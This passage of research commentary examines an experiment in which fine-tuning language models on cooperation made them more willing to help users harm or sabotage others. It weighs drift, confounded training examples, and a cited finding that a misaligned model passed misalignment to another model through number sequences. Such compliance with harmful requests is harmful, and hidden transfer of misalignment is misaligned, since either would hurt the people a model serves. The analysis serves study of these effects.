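In Hunter and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning on cooperation made the models more willing to help users harm or sabotage someone, by 0.84 standard deviations on average. It also raised punitiveness by 0.62 and lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each. One would have expected the models to become kinder and more careful, because cooperation has a loading of 0.78 on the factor that also includes honesty and rule-based ethics, and in people it is associated with kindness.

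The three factors can be real and still fail to predict this. Agreeableness, care and punitiveness belong mainly to a different factor from cooperation, and the analysis keeps the factors uncorrelated. Compliance with harmful requests wasn't among the 19 traits analyzed. Even for those 19 traits, factors that account for half the variance leave typical errors about 71% (√0.5) as large as the original spread. With errors that large, a change predicted to be an improvement can turn out to be harmful. Psychologists had the same difficulty when they tried to predict single acts from broad traits.

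Drift probably explains part of the result. In Qwen3.5-9B, training the other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.56, so much of the increase may be unrelated to cooperation. Drift also lowered care for the user in that model by more than cooperation training did across the three models. The raw figures therefore don't show that a drive toward cooperation makes a model care less about people.

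The training examples may explain another part. An answer that shows cooperation may also show a willingness to do whatever someone asks, and the model could learn both. Hunter and colleagues tried to prevent this by scoring every example on the other traits and replacing questions whose answers differed too much on several of them. They acknowledge that no example expresses only one trait.

Some of what a model learns from its examples may not be visible in them. In an earlier test, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers that other models had written without being told to show any trait. When a Qwen model had written the answers, Llama's traits shifted toward Qwen's, with a correlation of 0.90. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a more extreme case where a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. Training another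 model on these sequences could make that model misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

Compliance with harmful requests rose in all three of Hunter's models after training on cooperation, so the rise is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. But all three learned from the same 50 examples, and the researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. A peculiarity of those examples could have caused the agreement and some of the 0.71 correlation between models. Repeating the training with new examples of cooperation, written by a different model, would help show whether the side effect comes from the trait or the data.
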